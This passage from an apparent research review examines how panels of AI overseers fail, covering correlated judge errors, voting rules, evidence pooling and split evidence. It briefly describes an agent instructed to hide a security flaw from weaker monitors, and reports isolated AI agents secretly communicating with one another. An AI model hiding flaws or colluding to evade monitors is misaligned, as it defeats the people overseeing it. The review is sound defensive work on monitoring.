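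Later work measured r directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave four tasks to nine models from seven developers.

| Task | r | Effective votes | Majority right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same, with other sentences | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
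| Which chatbot answer is better? | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the first task, Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised r to 0.46. In the first three tasks, an answer is wrong if it differs from the most common answer among 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 votes.

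Larger panels did little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found about two effective votes among 32 models. The count depends on the measure, and they also found that it would take between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people to match the spread of human opinion as closely as the panel did.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations had about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat each individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions but was often outvoted. To choose the best model over the panel, a company needs cases with known answers to identify which model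 is best.

### Mixing models from different developers

An obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two overseers accept false claims at rates a and b, and r is the correlation between those errors, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

ab + r √(a(1 − a)) √(b(1 − b))

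Suppose two overseers each miss a third of harmful changes, and the correlation between their misses, r, is 0.36. Then 19% of harmful changes get past both. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 17%. Keeping r at 0.36 but improving each overseer so that it misses only a quarter of harmful changes reduces it to 13%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations in this example with one method of reading a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, r fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different developers.

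Choosing a panel by its members' actual errors seems more promising. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The replacements ranked 15th or lower in accuracy, but they raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points because they made different mistakes from the remaining models. This method needs cases with known answers to identify each model's errors.

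A company can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, and nobody needs to know which claim is false to detect it. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so an overseer trained to be consistent would pass it while being just as wrong.

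### What independence means

UK AISI's question about how to define independence is still open, but these results show that it is not enough for overseers to come from different developers, or for the correlation (r) between their errors to be zero. Suppose three overseers are each wrong a third of the time, with no correlation between any two of them. If their errors are fully independent, the majority is right 74% of the time. But zero correlation between pairs also allows other patterns. If nobody is wrong in a third of cases, one overseer is wrong in another third, and two are wrong in the rest, the majority is right 67% of the time. If, out of every nine cases, all three are wrong in one, exactly one is wrong in six, and nobody is wrong in two, the majority is right 89% of the time.

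Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations between models' errors do not determine how often all the models fail at once. When 67 models answered 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Some of the 17 problems might have wrong answers in the answer key, which would look the same. If all 17 are real failures, no vote among the models' answers could be right on more than 94.8% of the problems.

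A company should therefore measure how often the whole panel misses a harmful change, using cases where it knows the answer. Giving overseers different evidence might lower that rate. The company must also check that the overseers are separate, since METR found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Anyone who reads the panel's verdicts also has to allow for shared errors, and people often don't. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate an unknown number from several computer-generated reports. In one version the reports were independent, while in another participants saw the first report and then its average with each of the others.

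Suppose the underlying reports are 20, 8, 8 and 8, so the best estimate is their average, 11. The participant sees 20, 14, 14 and 14, where each 14 is the average of the 20 and an 8. Averaging these four figures gives 15.5, which is too high because the 20 contributes to all of them. The participant knows the 20 and can easily work out each 8. Many participants nevertheless treated the figures as independent, so their estimates moved too far towards the repeated report. Most had the arithmetic skills to do better, and drawing their attention to the underlying reports helped a great deal.

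A manager who sees nine matching verdicts could make a similar mistake. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs in the first task and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Alongside the verdicts, the manager should see how often the panel has been wrong in the past when it was unanimous.

### Why a unanimity rule changes votes

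So far we have assumed that each overseer votes according to its own signal. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that under some rules, a voter who wants the right verdict should not vote this way. A vote matters only when it changes the result. Under majority rule, this happens when the other votes are equally split, as Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* explains. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted guilty.

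Suppose the payment company declares a change harmful only if all three overseers vote "harmful", and the message reader has a "harmless" signal. Its vote matters only if the other two vote "harmful". If they follow their signals, there are then two signals for harm and one against. The odds are two to one that the change is harmful, so the message reader should vote "harmful" too.

If everyone always reasoned this way, the votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, an overseer with a "harmless" signal votes "harmful" 32% of the time. The panel then condemns 16% of harmless changes, compared with 4% if everyone followed their signals. Its verdict is right 65% of the time, compared with 74% under majority rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that when a jury must be unanimous, the risk of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the jury's size.

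Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this with juries of three and six. When conviction required a unanimous vote, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict although their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, these juries convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority-rule juries did. The researchers could explain both results by assuming that people sometimes vote for the worse option by mistake, and under unanimity one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction.

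Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, found that discussion mattered more than the voting rule. They compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, in groups with common interests and groups with conflicting ones. Without discussion, outcomes differed significantly between rules. When members could talk before voting, most of the difference disappeared and groups made better decisions under every rule. This makes sense if members reveal their signals, because everyone then votes on the same evidence. AI overseers may reveal less of what they know, as Galanis's trading agents did.

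### When one overseer can block

Safety schemes often let any single overseer block an action. Approval then requires a unanimous vote, so the same problem arises in reverse. An overseer with a "harmful" signal can change the result only if the other two vote "harmless". In that case the odds are two to one that the change is harmless, so an overseer that cares equally about both kinds of mistake should sometimes vote "harmless" despite its signal. Rewarding everyone for the panel's accuracy discourages copying when overseers decide in sequence, but here it could lead them to withhold "harmful" votes. The company can avoid this by rewarding each overseer for an accurate report of its own evidence and letting a program apply the blocking rule.

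The next table assumes that overseers do report their signals and that each signal is right two times in three. In the columns with shared errors, all the overseers give the same verdict in 40% of cases and judge independently in the rest. This gives r = 0.4, close to the value Kohli measured.

| Panel and rule | Missed harms, independent | False alarms, independent | Missed harms, r = 0.4 | False alarms, r = 0.4 |
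|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, any may block | 4% | 70% | 16% | 56% |
| Three, majority | 26% | 26% | 29% | 29% |
| Nine, any may block | under 0.1% | 97% | 13% | 72% |
| Nine, majority | 14% | 14% | 22% | 22% |

The blocking rule's main advantage is that it misses few harmful changes, and shared errors weaken this advantage the most. With nine independent overseers, the rule misses almost none, but with an r of 0.4 it misses about one in eight, and adding more overseers would not help.

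If half of all changes are harmful, letting any one of three overseers block a change is better than majority rule when a missed harm is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. In practice harm is much rarer. Suppose 10 changes in 1,000 are harmful, and each overseer catches two thirds of them but raises a false alarm on only 5% of harmless changes. If errors are independent, the blocking rule misses 0.4 harmful changes on average and stops 141 harmless ones, while majority rule misses 2.6 and stops 7. If every stopped change gets a full reading of the evidence, blocking requires about 60 extra readings for each additional harmful change it catches. That may be worthwhile for payment software, but less so if the full reading needs a scarce human expert.

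### Two proposals with guarantees

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a scheme that adds up the differences between each overseer's scores for a proposed action and a cautious one. The scheme can adjust itself as results come in. The company chooses a target rate of bad outcomes. After each bad outcome, the scheme gives the overseers' concerns more weight, and after each good one, slightly less. The rate of bad outcomes can exceed the target only by a margin that shrinks towards zero over time.

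This guarantee holds even when the overseers' errors are correlated, because the scheme responds to actual outcomes. But it requires that the cautious action is always harmless, that the overseers score every other action at least somewhat differently from it, and that the company learns about bad outcomes. Delays and random errors in that feedback weaken the guarantee only a little. The guarantee covers only the long-run rate, so it is a poor safeguard against a rare catastrophe.

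In a test on 300 software problems, an AI agent wrote three solutions to each, and in half the cases it was told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model reviewed each solution in ten separate runs, and in each run it was given the proposed code and four random files. With a target of 5%, the scheme accepted flawed code in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55% without oversight. But it solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% for always choosing the cautious solution and 29.0% for always choosing the most thorough one, so it met its target largely by being cautious. A majority vote with an adjustable threshold did about as well while conditions were stable, but it exceeded the target substantially when attacks suddenly became more common.

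Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, define a standard called k-oversight, which requires that before any harmful outcome at least k agents each had a way to prevent it, whatever the others did. This protects against k − 1 agents colluding. They prove that if some division of control among agents achieves k-oversight, then a division among only k agents does too, and they give an efficient method for finding such a division.

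Suppose the three payment overseers vote in turn. If any one of them can block a change, each could have prevented every harmful approval, so the panel has three-oversight. Under majority rule, it doesn't even have one-oversight. If the first two approve, the third can no longer stop the change, and neither of the first two could have stopped it alone, because the other two overseers might both have approved.

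However, the standard concerns control, not knowledge. Each overseer in the account 99 case could have blocked the change, but none knew there was a reason to.

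## Open discussion and the facts that nobody mentions

In the account 99 case, the overseers could have found a reason to block the change if the code reader had mentioned the exemption and the log reader had mentioned the payment. But groups of people and groups of AI models are both surprisingly bad at pooling complementary evidence through discussion. They talk mostly about what everyone already knows, and often never mention facts that only one member holds.

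### Four village leaders and a flood

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes a task in which four village leaders must choose where to evacuate after heavy rain. The villagers can reach West City over a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, and North Hill by a driveway or on foot. All four leaders know these three facts about the routes and four others: West City's hotels are ready with supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, the school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. On these seven facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

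Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. The driveway to North Hill is still open, so North Hill is the right answer. No leader can work this out alone, and the group needs all four facts. If nobody mentions the fire, for example, East Town still looks safe.

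This is a *hidden profile*, a task in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option and the scattered facts together reveal the right one. Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 25 years of such experiments. As Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Consilience*, the meta-analysis found that groups talked substantially more about shared information than about private information and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

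### Why shared facts dominate the conversation

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact they all know comes up 76% of the time, because any of them can raise it, but a fact only one of them knows comes up just 30% of the time. If each person holds one such private fact, all four come up in fewer than one discussion in a hundred. Even if each person had an 80% chance of mentioning their private fact, the group would hear all four only 41% of the time.

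Members also arrive with a preference formed from facts that point the wrong way. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people looked for confirmation of their first choice and dissent helped groups recover. A private fact may therefore have little effect even when somebody mentions it. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) treats discussing information and processing it as separate problems. In its model, a group can do too little of either, or do it in too biased a way.

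### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles, which they released in 2025 and published in 2026. They designed three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments with people, and kept 57 of the 200 that GPT-4.1 wrote for them. On those 57, GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when they had every fact, and at most 20% of the time when each had only the shared facts and its own.

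The team then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions for each task. The agents took turns speaking one or two sentences at a time, and did not know that the others had different facts. After the discussion, they chose the right answer 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Each task has three options, so the groups did slightly worse than random guessing. Before the discussion, no model was right more than 22% of the time.

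Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1%, but this was 31 percentage points below its score with all the facts. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the gap was 75 points. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it would do in a group.

People had similar trouble. Li and colleagues recruited 24 groups of four for three of the tasks and gave them 15 minutes to chat. Each person earned a dollar for the right answer and another if the whole group got it right. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts from the start scored 60.4%. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, and scored 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap between the initial and full-information scores for the human groups, and about a third for the GPT-4.1 groups.

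Larger groups generally did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four, and less than one in groups of seven. The trend is uneven, and the results for five, six and seven agents come from only five tasks each. It also mixes the effect of group size with the effect of having more facts to share, because in the tasks that GPT-4.1 wrote, each extra member brings another private fact that the group needs. If each member independently has an 80% chance of mentioning their fact, a group of seven hears all the facts only 21% of the time. An extra overseer who reads a source that another overseer has already read would not add another fact that has to be mentioned.

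### Getting the facts into the open

The agents might have failed either because they did not share the facts or because they could not combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on a sample of 18 tasks.

| What happened in the discussion | GPT-4.1 right | Gemini-2.5-Flash right |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
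| Agents followed a two-stage routine | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message included everything it knew | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When all the facts were shared, both models almost always found the answer, so the main problem was the failure to share them. The table may overstate the improvement, because open discussion went unusually badly on these 18 tasks. In open discussion, Gemini-2.5-Flash was right 55.0% of the time over all 65 tasks, and GPT-4.1 was right 32.1% of the time over the 58 tasks with four agents.

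In the last row, the experimenters attached the facts automatically, which worked better than asking the agents to share them. On the three tasks that the human groups also did, GPT-4.1 agents were right 46.7% of the time when told to share all their information, and 36.7% when told only that others might know different things. Both figures are higher than the 23.3% without such instructions, but well below the 73.3% with all the facts. The limit of one or two sentences per message may have made it hard for the agents to share everything.

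The two-stage routine is a more promising way to ask. In each of two rounds, every agent gives one or two facts that matter for the decision and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then every agent summarises the strongest evidence and what is still uncertain, and votes. In a hidden profile, the leading option is usually wrong and the private facts often count against it, so asking for doubts is likely to bring those facts out. But in most of these tasks each agent had only one private fact. An overseer with hundreds of findings could give two facts a round and still leave out the one that matters.

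### Assigning someone to disagree

Managers sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to stop a group from agreeing too soon. Li and colleagues tried this with groups of four agents by instructing some of them to be adversarial. With one adversarial agent, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but it fell back when there were more. GPT-4.1-mini did best when all four were adversarial. GPT-5-mini was never right without an adversarial agent and was right 36% of the time with two or three. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy dropped from 88.9% with no adversarial agents to 30.6% with one.

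A company therefore can't assume that a devil's advocate will help, and would have to test one on the model it uses. An assigned dissenter objects whether or not it has contrary evidence. Mansuri and colleagues cite human research on dissent, but dissent is more useful to a panel of overseers when it comes from a member who has seen something the others haven't.

Mansuri and colleagues model when such a member can change the group's mind. Suppose nearly everyone has the wrong answer. An agent with the right one goes along with the majority in public with probability c. If it does, its private answer also changes with probability a. If it speaks up instead, agents reconsider, and the net effect is to add right answers at a rate γ. The number of agents with the right answer is then multiplied in each round by

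1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

This is greater than 1 only if c is below γ/(γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, for example, the threshold is 55%, so agents who disagree must speak up at least 45% of the time for the right answer to spread.

The researchers estimated these rates for nine models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a task in which five agents compared two job candidates. The further a group was above its threshold, the less it gained from discussion. The same pattern held on HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on multi-step questions. Agents withheld dissent less often when told to state their honest answer even if everyone else disagreed, and more often when told that their group valued agreement.

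Requiring agents to state their private answers helped only one of four AI models, because the other three's private answers already matched their public ones. The mathematical model underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when agents shared private clues with the group, which the mathematical model leaves out. The evidence an overseer shares may therefore matter more than its vote.

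Models that reason before answering tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the right one. The older GPT-4o-mini shared enough evidence more often, but used it less well. Galanis's trading agents also kept their signals private, but they were competing for money, whereas these agents had a common task. Removing competition is evidently not enough to make agents share what they know.

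### Choosing who speaks next

Babu and colleagues' method, also called Consilience, uses a program to steer the discussion. After every message, each agent privately reports a probability for each option. The program uses these reports and the transcript to measure the group's uncertainty, the disagreement among its members, the discussion's length, whether the last message repeated old information or added new evidence, and whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence. It then makes one of four requests: challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, give a new fact, or share the facts that best separate the options. It sends the first two requests to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's, and the last two to the agent that has spoken least.

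Across 12 models, the best version was right on 83% of HiddenBench tasks, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. This version used fixed rules to choose its requests and did slightly better than versions that used a language model or a small trained network. The newest model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was right 43% of the time when agents took turns, 95% when a single agent had all the facts, and 100% with the fixed rules. When Babu and colleagues removed one kind of request at a time, accuracy fell most when they removed the request that asks the quietest agent for its most useful facts.

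Consilience also comes with a narrow statistical guarantee. The program can test all four requests to find which most improves a score based on its measurements. The guarantee limits how far the request it first proposed is likely to fall short of the best one in a given round. It does not ensure that the score tracks the truth or that the final answer is right. Testing the requests also seems to add little accuracy, since the fixed rules averaged 82% over the same 12 models without it. A company could probably get most of the benefit from the simple rules, with much less computing.

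On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, ordinary discussion produced the right answer 50% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right only 37% of the time. The best version of Consilience reached 67%. A reader who has all the evidence may still use it badly, so a company should measure the pooled benchmark with a judge that is good at the task.

### Newer models, and facts without commentary

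*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) reports HiddenBench results for Qwen3.8-27B, a more recent model than those in the original study. Four copies of the model each had part of the evidence.

| What the agents passed on | Right |
|---|---|
| Answers and reasons, in a two-round debate | 68.8% |
| The same over three rounds, with a hint that the facts were split | 84.1% |
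| All their facts, with comments | 88.1% |
| Their private facts only, word for word | 95.9% |
| All their facts with comments, plus private facts word for word | 97.2% |
| Nothing: one agent had all the facts | 94.2% |

Debate worked much better than with most of the older models, but the agents did better still when they passed on their private facts word for word, with or without comments. In a debate, an agent often draws a conclusion from partial evidence, and the agents reading it adopt the conclusion without learning the facts they lack. Comments can mislead even an agent that has all the facts, as an argument did in an example from He and colleagues.

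These tasks consist of a few short, clearly worded facts. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical papers and software, and identified a minimal set of key facts needed to solve each problem. Across eight models, teams with these facts split among their members succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than a single model that had them all. When the members also had to find the facts in the source documents, success fell by another 19.9 points. Even a perfect discussion could recover only the first loss, because members can't share facts they haven't noticed.

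### When the overseers can't share everything

Full disclosure works so well in these experiments that a company should use it whenever it can. The payment company faces three obstacles to doing so.

The first is length, since the code, logs and messages, and even the findings, may be too long for everyone to read. He and colleagues simulated this by letting each agent read only one message from another agent. Accuracy was 49.6% when agents had to use this allowance themselves and 67.7% when they could give it to another agent. It rose to 86.3% when the researchers gave one agent every agent's allowance, so that it could read every fact. Most of the other models they tested rarely chose such a reader themselves, so the company should appoint one.

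Strict limits on message length save tokens but make teams less likely to succeed. In legal tasks, Park and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3% of the time with messages of up to 32 tokens and 78.6% with up to 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further improvement.

Confidentiality is easier to handle if information can flow in one direction. The log reader isn't allowed to show customers' bank details to the code reader, but the code reader can tell the log reader that accounts beginning with 99 skip the fraud check. The log reader can then search for such accounts and report that it found a real payment, without naming the customer. In general, the less sensitive findings should go to the overseer with access to the more sensitive source. If neither reader is allowed to know what the other's source contains, the company needs a reader with access to both or a market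 like those described earlier.

The hardest problem is that overseers don't know which facts matter. The code reader thinks the exemption is ordinary, so it won't mention it when asked for important facts. A coordinator's question won't bring it out either, unless the coordinator happens to ask about exemptions. Park and colleagues saw this in financial tasks when one member held nearly all the key facts. The coordinator asked that member about only part of its evidence, and the team did 31 points worse than teams whose members took turns addressing the whole problem. When the facts were spread evenly, the difference was 18 points. Much of the extra 13-point loss disappeared when the question included a list of the topics the member's evidence covered and an instruction to report on each.

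The payment company should limit commentary rather than silence overseers that seem to have nothing relevant. In a set of tax cases, members without any key fact read other source material and wrote messages about it, and deleting those messages raised the success rate from 21% to 69%. But Park and colleagues knew in advance which members had no key fact, and the payment company doesn't. In the account 99 case, it might have silenced the two overseers it most needed to hear.

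### What the first round should require

The first round should collect findings before the overseers discuss them. Each overseer commits to a verdict that the others can't see, then submits a list of findings, quoted word for word with their locations. A program can check that each quotation appears in the source and release all the lists at the same time.

The instructions should list the kinds of facts to report, because overseers can't yet tell which facts are important. For payment software, the list could include every exception to a rule, every account or supplier that the software treats differently, and every new type of payment. The code reader would then have to report the exemption for account numbers beginning with 99, even though it considers the exemption harmless. Each overseer should also report the finding that counts most against its own verdict, since reasoning models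 tend to leave such findings out.

In the second round, each overseer searches its own source for anything that appears in the other lists. A log reader that had ignored the payment to account 99 would now have a reason to look for it. The overseers should wait until after this search to discuss what the findings mean or to pass all the lists to one reader for a verdict. Nobody has tested this exact procedure, but its main parts resemble the methods that worked best on HiddenBench.

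The procedure still depends on the people who write the instructions. If they don't think to ask about exemptions, the code reader may leave the number out. A longer list of categories, however, produces more findings for everyone to read. A company could reduce the risk of omissions by having a second overseer read each source and make its own list without any categories, though this requires another full reading.

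## Giving each overseer different evidence on purpose

In the hidden-profile experiments, groups did best when every member had every fact. This suggests that a company should show every overseer all its evidence whenever it can. But one misleading document can then fool the whole panel, so some researchers recommend splitting the evidence even when every overseer could see all of it.

### How a split lowers error correlation

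Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, give a formula for the effect. The *public share*, written s, is the fraction of the evidence that every overseer sees. The designer divides the rest so that each remaining document goes to only one overseer. The correlation between two overseers' errors is then

r = s²V / (s²V + (1 − s)²W)

where V is the variance of the errors that come from shared evidence and W is the variance of those that come from private evidence. If V and W are equal, r is 1 when everything is shared, 0.5 when half is shared, and 0 when nothing is.

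The formula treats each overseer's error as a weighted sum, s times a shared error plus (1 − s) times a private one. Two overseers have only the shared error in common, which gives the numerator. The formula assumes that private errors are equally variable for all overseers and unrelated to one another and to the shared error. Private errors are probably related when the overseers are copies of one model, because the copies may misread different documents in the same way. If so, splitting the evidence lowers r by less than the formula predicts.

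Equal variances are also unlikely. Suppose all three overseers see the same 10 of 20 documents, and the designer divides the other 10 among them. Each overseer reads about 13 documents, three quarters of them shared. If every document adds an independent error of the same size, and overseers average over what they read, r is 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the panel has only 1.2 effective votes.

Lower correlation doesn't guarantee a better verdict either, because splitting the evidence makes the overseers more independent by leaving each of them less well informed. In this 20-document example, the panel's average has 17% less error variance than if all three overseers had read the same 13 documents, but 25% more than if they had all read all 20. In the payment case, if every overseer sees all three signals, each is right 74% of the time, and since r is 1, so is the panel. If each sees only one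 signal, r falls to 0, but each is right only 67% of the time, and a majority vote is again right 74% of the time.

In theory, then, a split helps when overseers can't read everything, or when they read everything but use it badly.

### InfoDelphi

Li and colleagues built a forecasting system, InfoDelphi, to test the idea on real questions. They took 250 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and collected up to 20 documents for each, all from before the outcome. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini then worked through the following steps:

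1. A program ranks the documents by how well their words match the question. It gives the top half to all three agents and deals out the rest in turn.
2. Each agent states a probability and writes an argument that cites the documents it relies on.
3. Each agent reads the others' arguments and the full text of every document they cited, but not their probabilities. It then states a new probability.
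4. The program averages the three new probabilities. An optional last step recalibrates the average by pulling it towards 30%, because the model tends to overestimate the chance of a yes.

One question was whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by November 30, 2025. The two had already met in August, before the market opened. Two agents took coverage of that summit as evidence for another meeting and estimated a 97% chance. The third, whose private documents described the summit as a past event with no follow-up planned, estimated 3%. After the exchange, all three estimates were 8% or lower. Trump and Putin did not meet again before the deadline.

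Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The table gives scores before recalibration, including scores on 231 questions from a second set, FutureX.

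| Method | Polymarket questions | FutureX questions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical evidence, agents exchange arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Identical evidence, agents exchange arguments only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Split evidence, agents exchange arguments only (InfoDelphi) | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| The same forecast every time, equal to the actual share of yes answers | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

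The methods in the first and third rows differ both in whether the evidence is split and in whether the probabilities are hidden, so the improvement between them can't be credited to the split alone. The second row separates the two effects. On the Polymarket questions, almost all the improvement came from hiding the probabilities. On FutureX, almost all of it came from splitting the evidence, and the improvement from the split was statistically significant. The experiment doesn't explain this difference, so a designer can't tell which result to expect on a new set of cases.

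The last row is more troubling because it shows that someone who ignored the documents and always gave the actual share of yes answers (23.2% and 35.5%) would have beaten all nine rival methods that Li and colleagues tried. Nobody knows that share exactly in advance, but the comparison suggests that much of the error came from saying yes too readily. When Li and colleagues recalibrated the debate with identical evidence in the same way as InfoDelphi, its scores fell to 0.1650 and 0.2064. InfoDelphi scored 0.1575 and 0.2006, but neither difference was statistically significant.

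The case for splitting is therefore modest, but the split did no measurable harm and saved about 20% of the reading compared with ordinary debate. It also needed little tuning, since scores were about the same with public shares of 30%, 50% and 70%, and assigning the documents at random lowered them very little.

Splitting documents among agents cannot correct an error that all the documents lead to. For another question, three agents estimated the probability that Starbucks would say "Comparable Sales" on an earnings call. The company's materials used "Comparable Store Sales", which didn't count. Each agent's documents contained the longer phrase, and all three estimates stayed above 90%, but the correct answer was no.

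### Debate over identical evidence

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) explain why agents may gain little from discussing evidence they have all read. They model an agent's belief as something like an urn of balls. An agent with two balls for the right answer and one for a wrong answer gives the right answer two times in three. After each round, the agent adds a matching ball for every answer it saw, including its own.

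Suppose five such agents debate. On average, 3⅓ of the five new balls are for the right answer, so the expected share of right balls is (2 + 3⅓)/8, which is still two thirds. A particular debate may drift towards the truth or away from it, but on average the agents' accuracy doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. The result requires each agent to have the same belief, on average, as the agents it hears from, a natural assumption for copies of one model with the same evidence.

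Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small Qwen model on seven benchmarks. A single copy was right 72.1% of the time. Voting without debate raised this to 76.9%, but accuracy fell to 73.8% when the copies debated for two rounds before voting, and to 70.5% when they debated for five. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, that five debate methods did not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods on nine benchmarks.

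The agents in this model only count answers. If good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, debate can improve accuracy, as it did on the question about Trump and Putin. But different evidence alone wouldn't be enough. Choi and colleagues extended their proof to agents with different beliefs and found that a measure of the group's collective belief still doesn't improve on average. So overseers who are given different evidence also need to respond to the evidence behind each answer, not just to how many agents gave it.

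A designer can also vary the starting answers instead of the evidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, sampled more answers than they needed and began the debate with as many different ones as possible. They also trained agents to state how confident they were and to take the others' confidence into account. These methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. Their proof that variety helps is less informative, because it assumes that debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers.

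Using different models also adds variety. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. They scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better. When the group was GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with the same information, discussion reduced the loss from 0.501 to 0.481, which was statistically significant. Groups of three copies of one model did slightly worse after discussion, though this could be chance.

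The study also compared shared with split information, but we can't learn much from that comparison because there was little of value to pool. The information consisted of AI-written summaries of human forecasters' comments, and models that received all of it forecast no better than models that received none. Discussion helped mixed groups about as much when information was split as when it was shared, although the gain with split information was not statistically significant.

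An AI judge may prefer the output of a debate when the people who use it don't. In Havranek and Irsova (2026), *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, economists each ranked three AI reports on a meta-analysis they had written, with 44 meta-analyses in total. They preferred a report that one model wrote in a single pass to reports from two debate tools, one of which used about thirty times as many tokens. An AI judge would have ranked that tool first. The economists were rating usefulness, so their ranking doesn't show which report found the most real errors. Still, a company that lets an AI judge choose its oversight protocol could spend a lot on discussion that doesn't help the people who read the results.

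### When shared evidence counts too often

Seeing the same estimates can affect people much as it affects models. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) report an experiment with 144 people. They found that even mild social influence made estimates less diverse without making the group more accurate, and left the truth nearer the edge of the group's range. People also became more confident.

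Influence doesn't always do this. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that it reliably improved group estimates in decentralised networks. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) offers a way to reconcile such findings. In its mathematical model, which reproduces the results of an earlier experiment, the effect of influence depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

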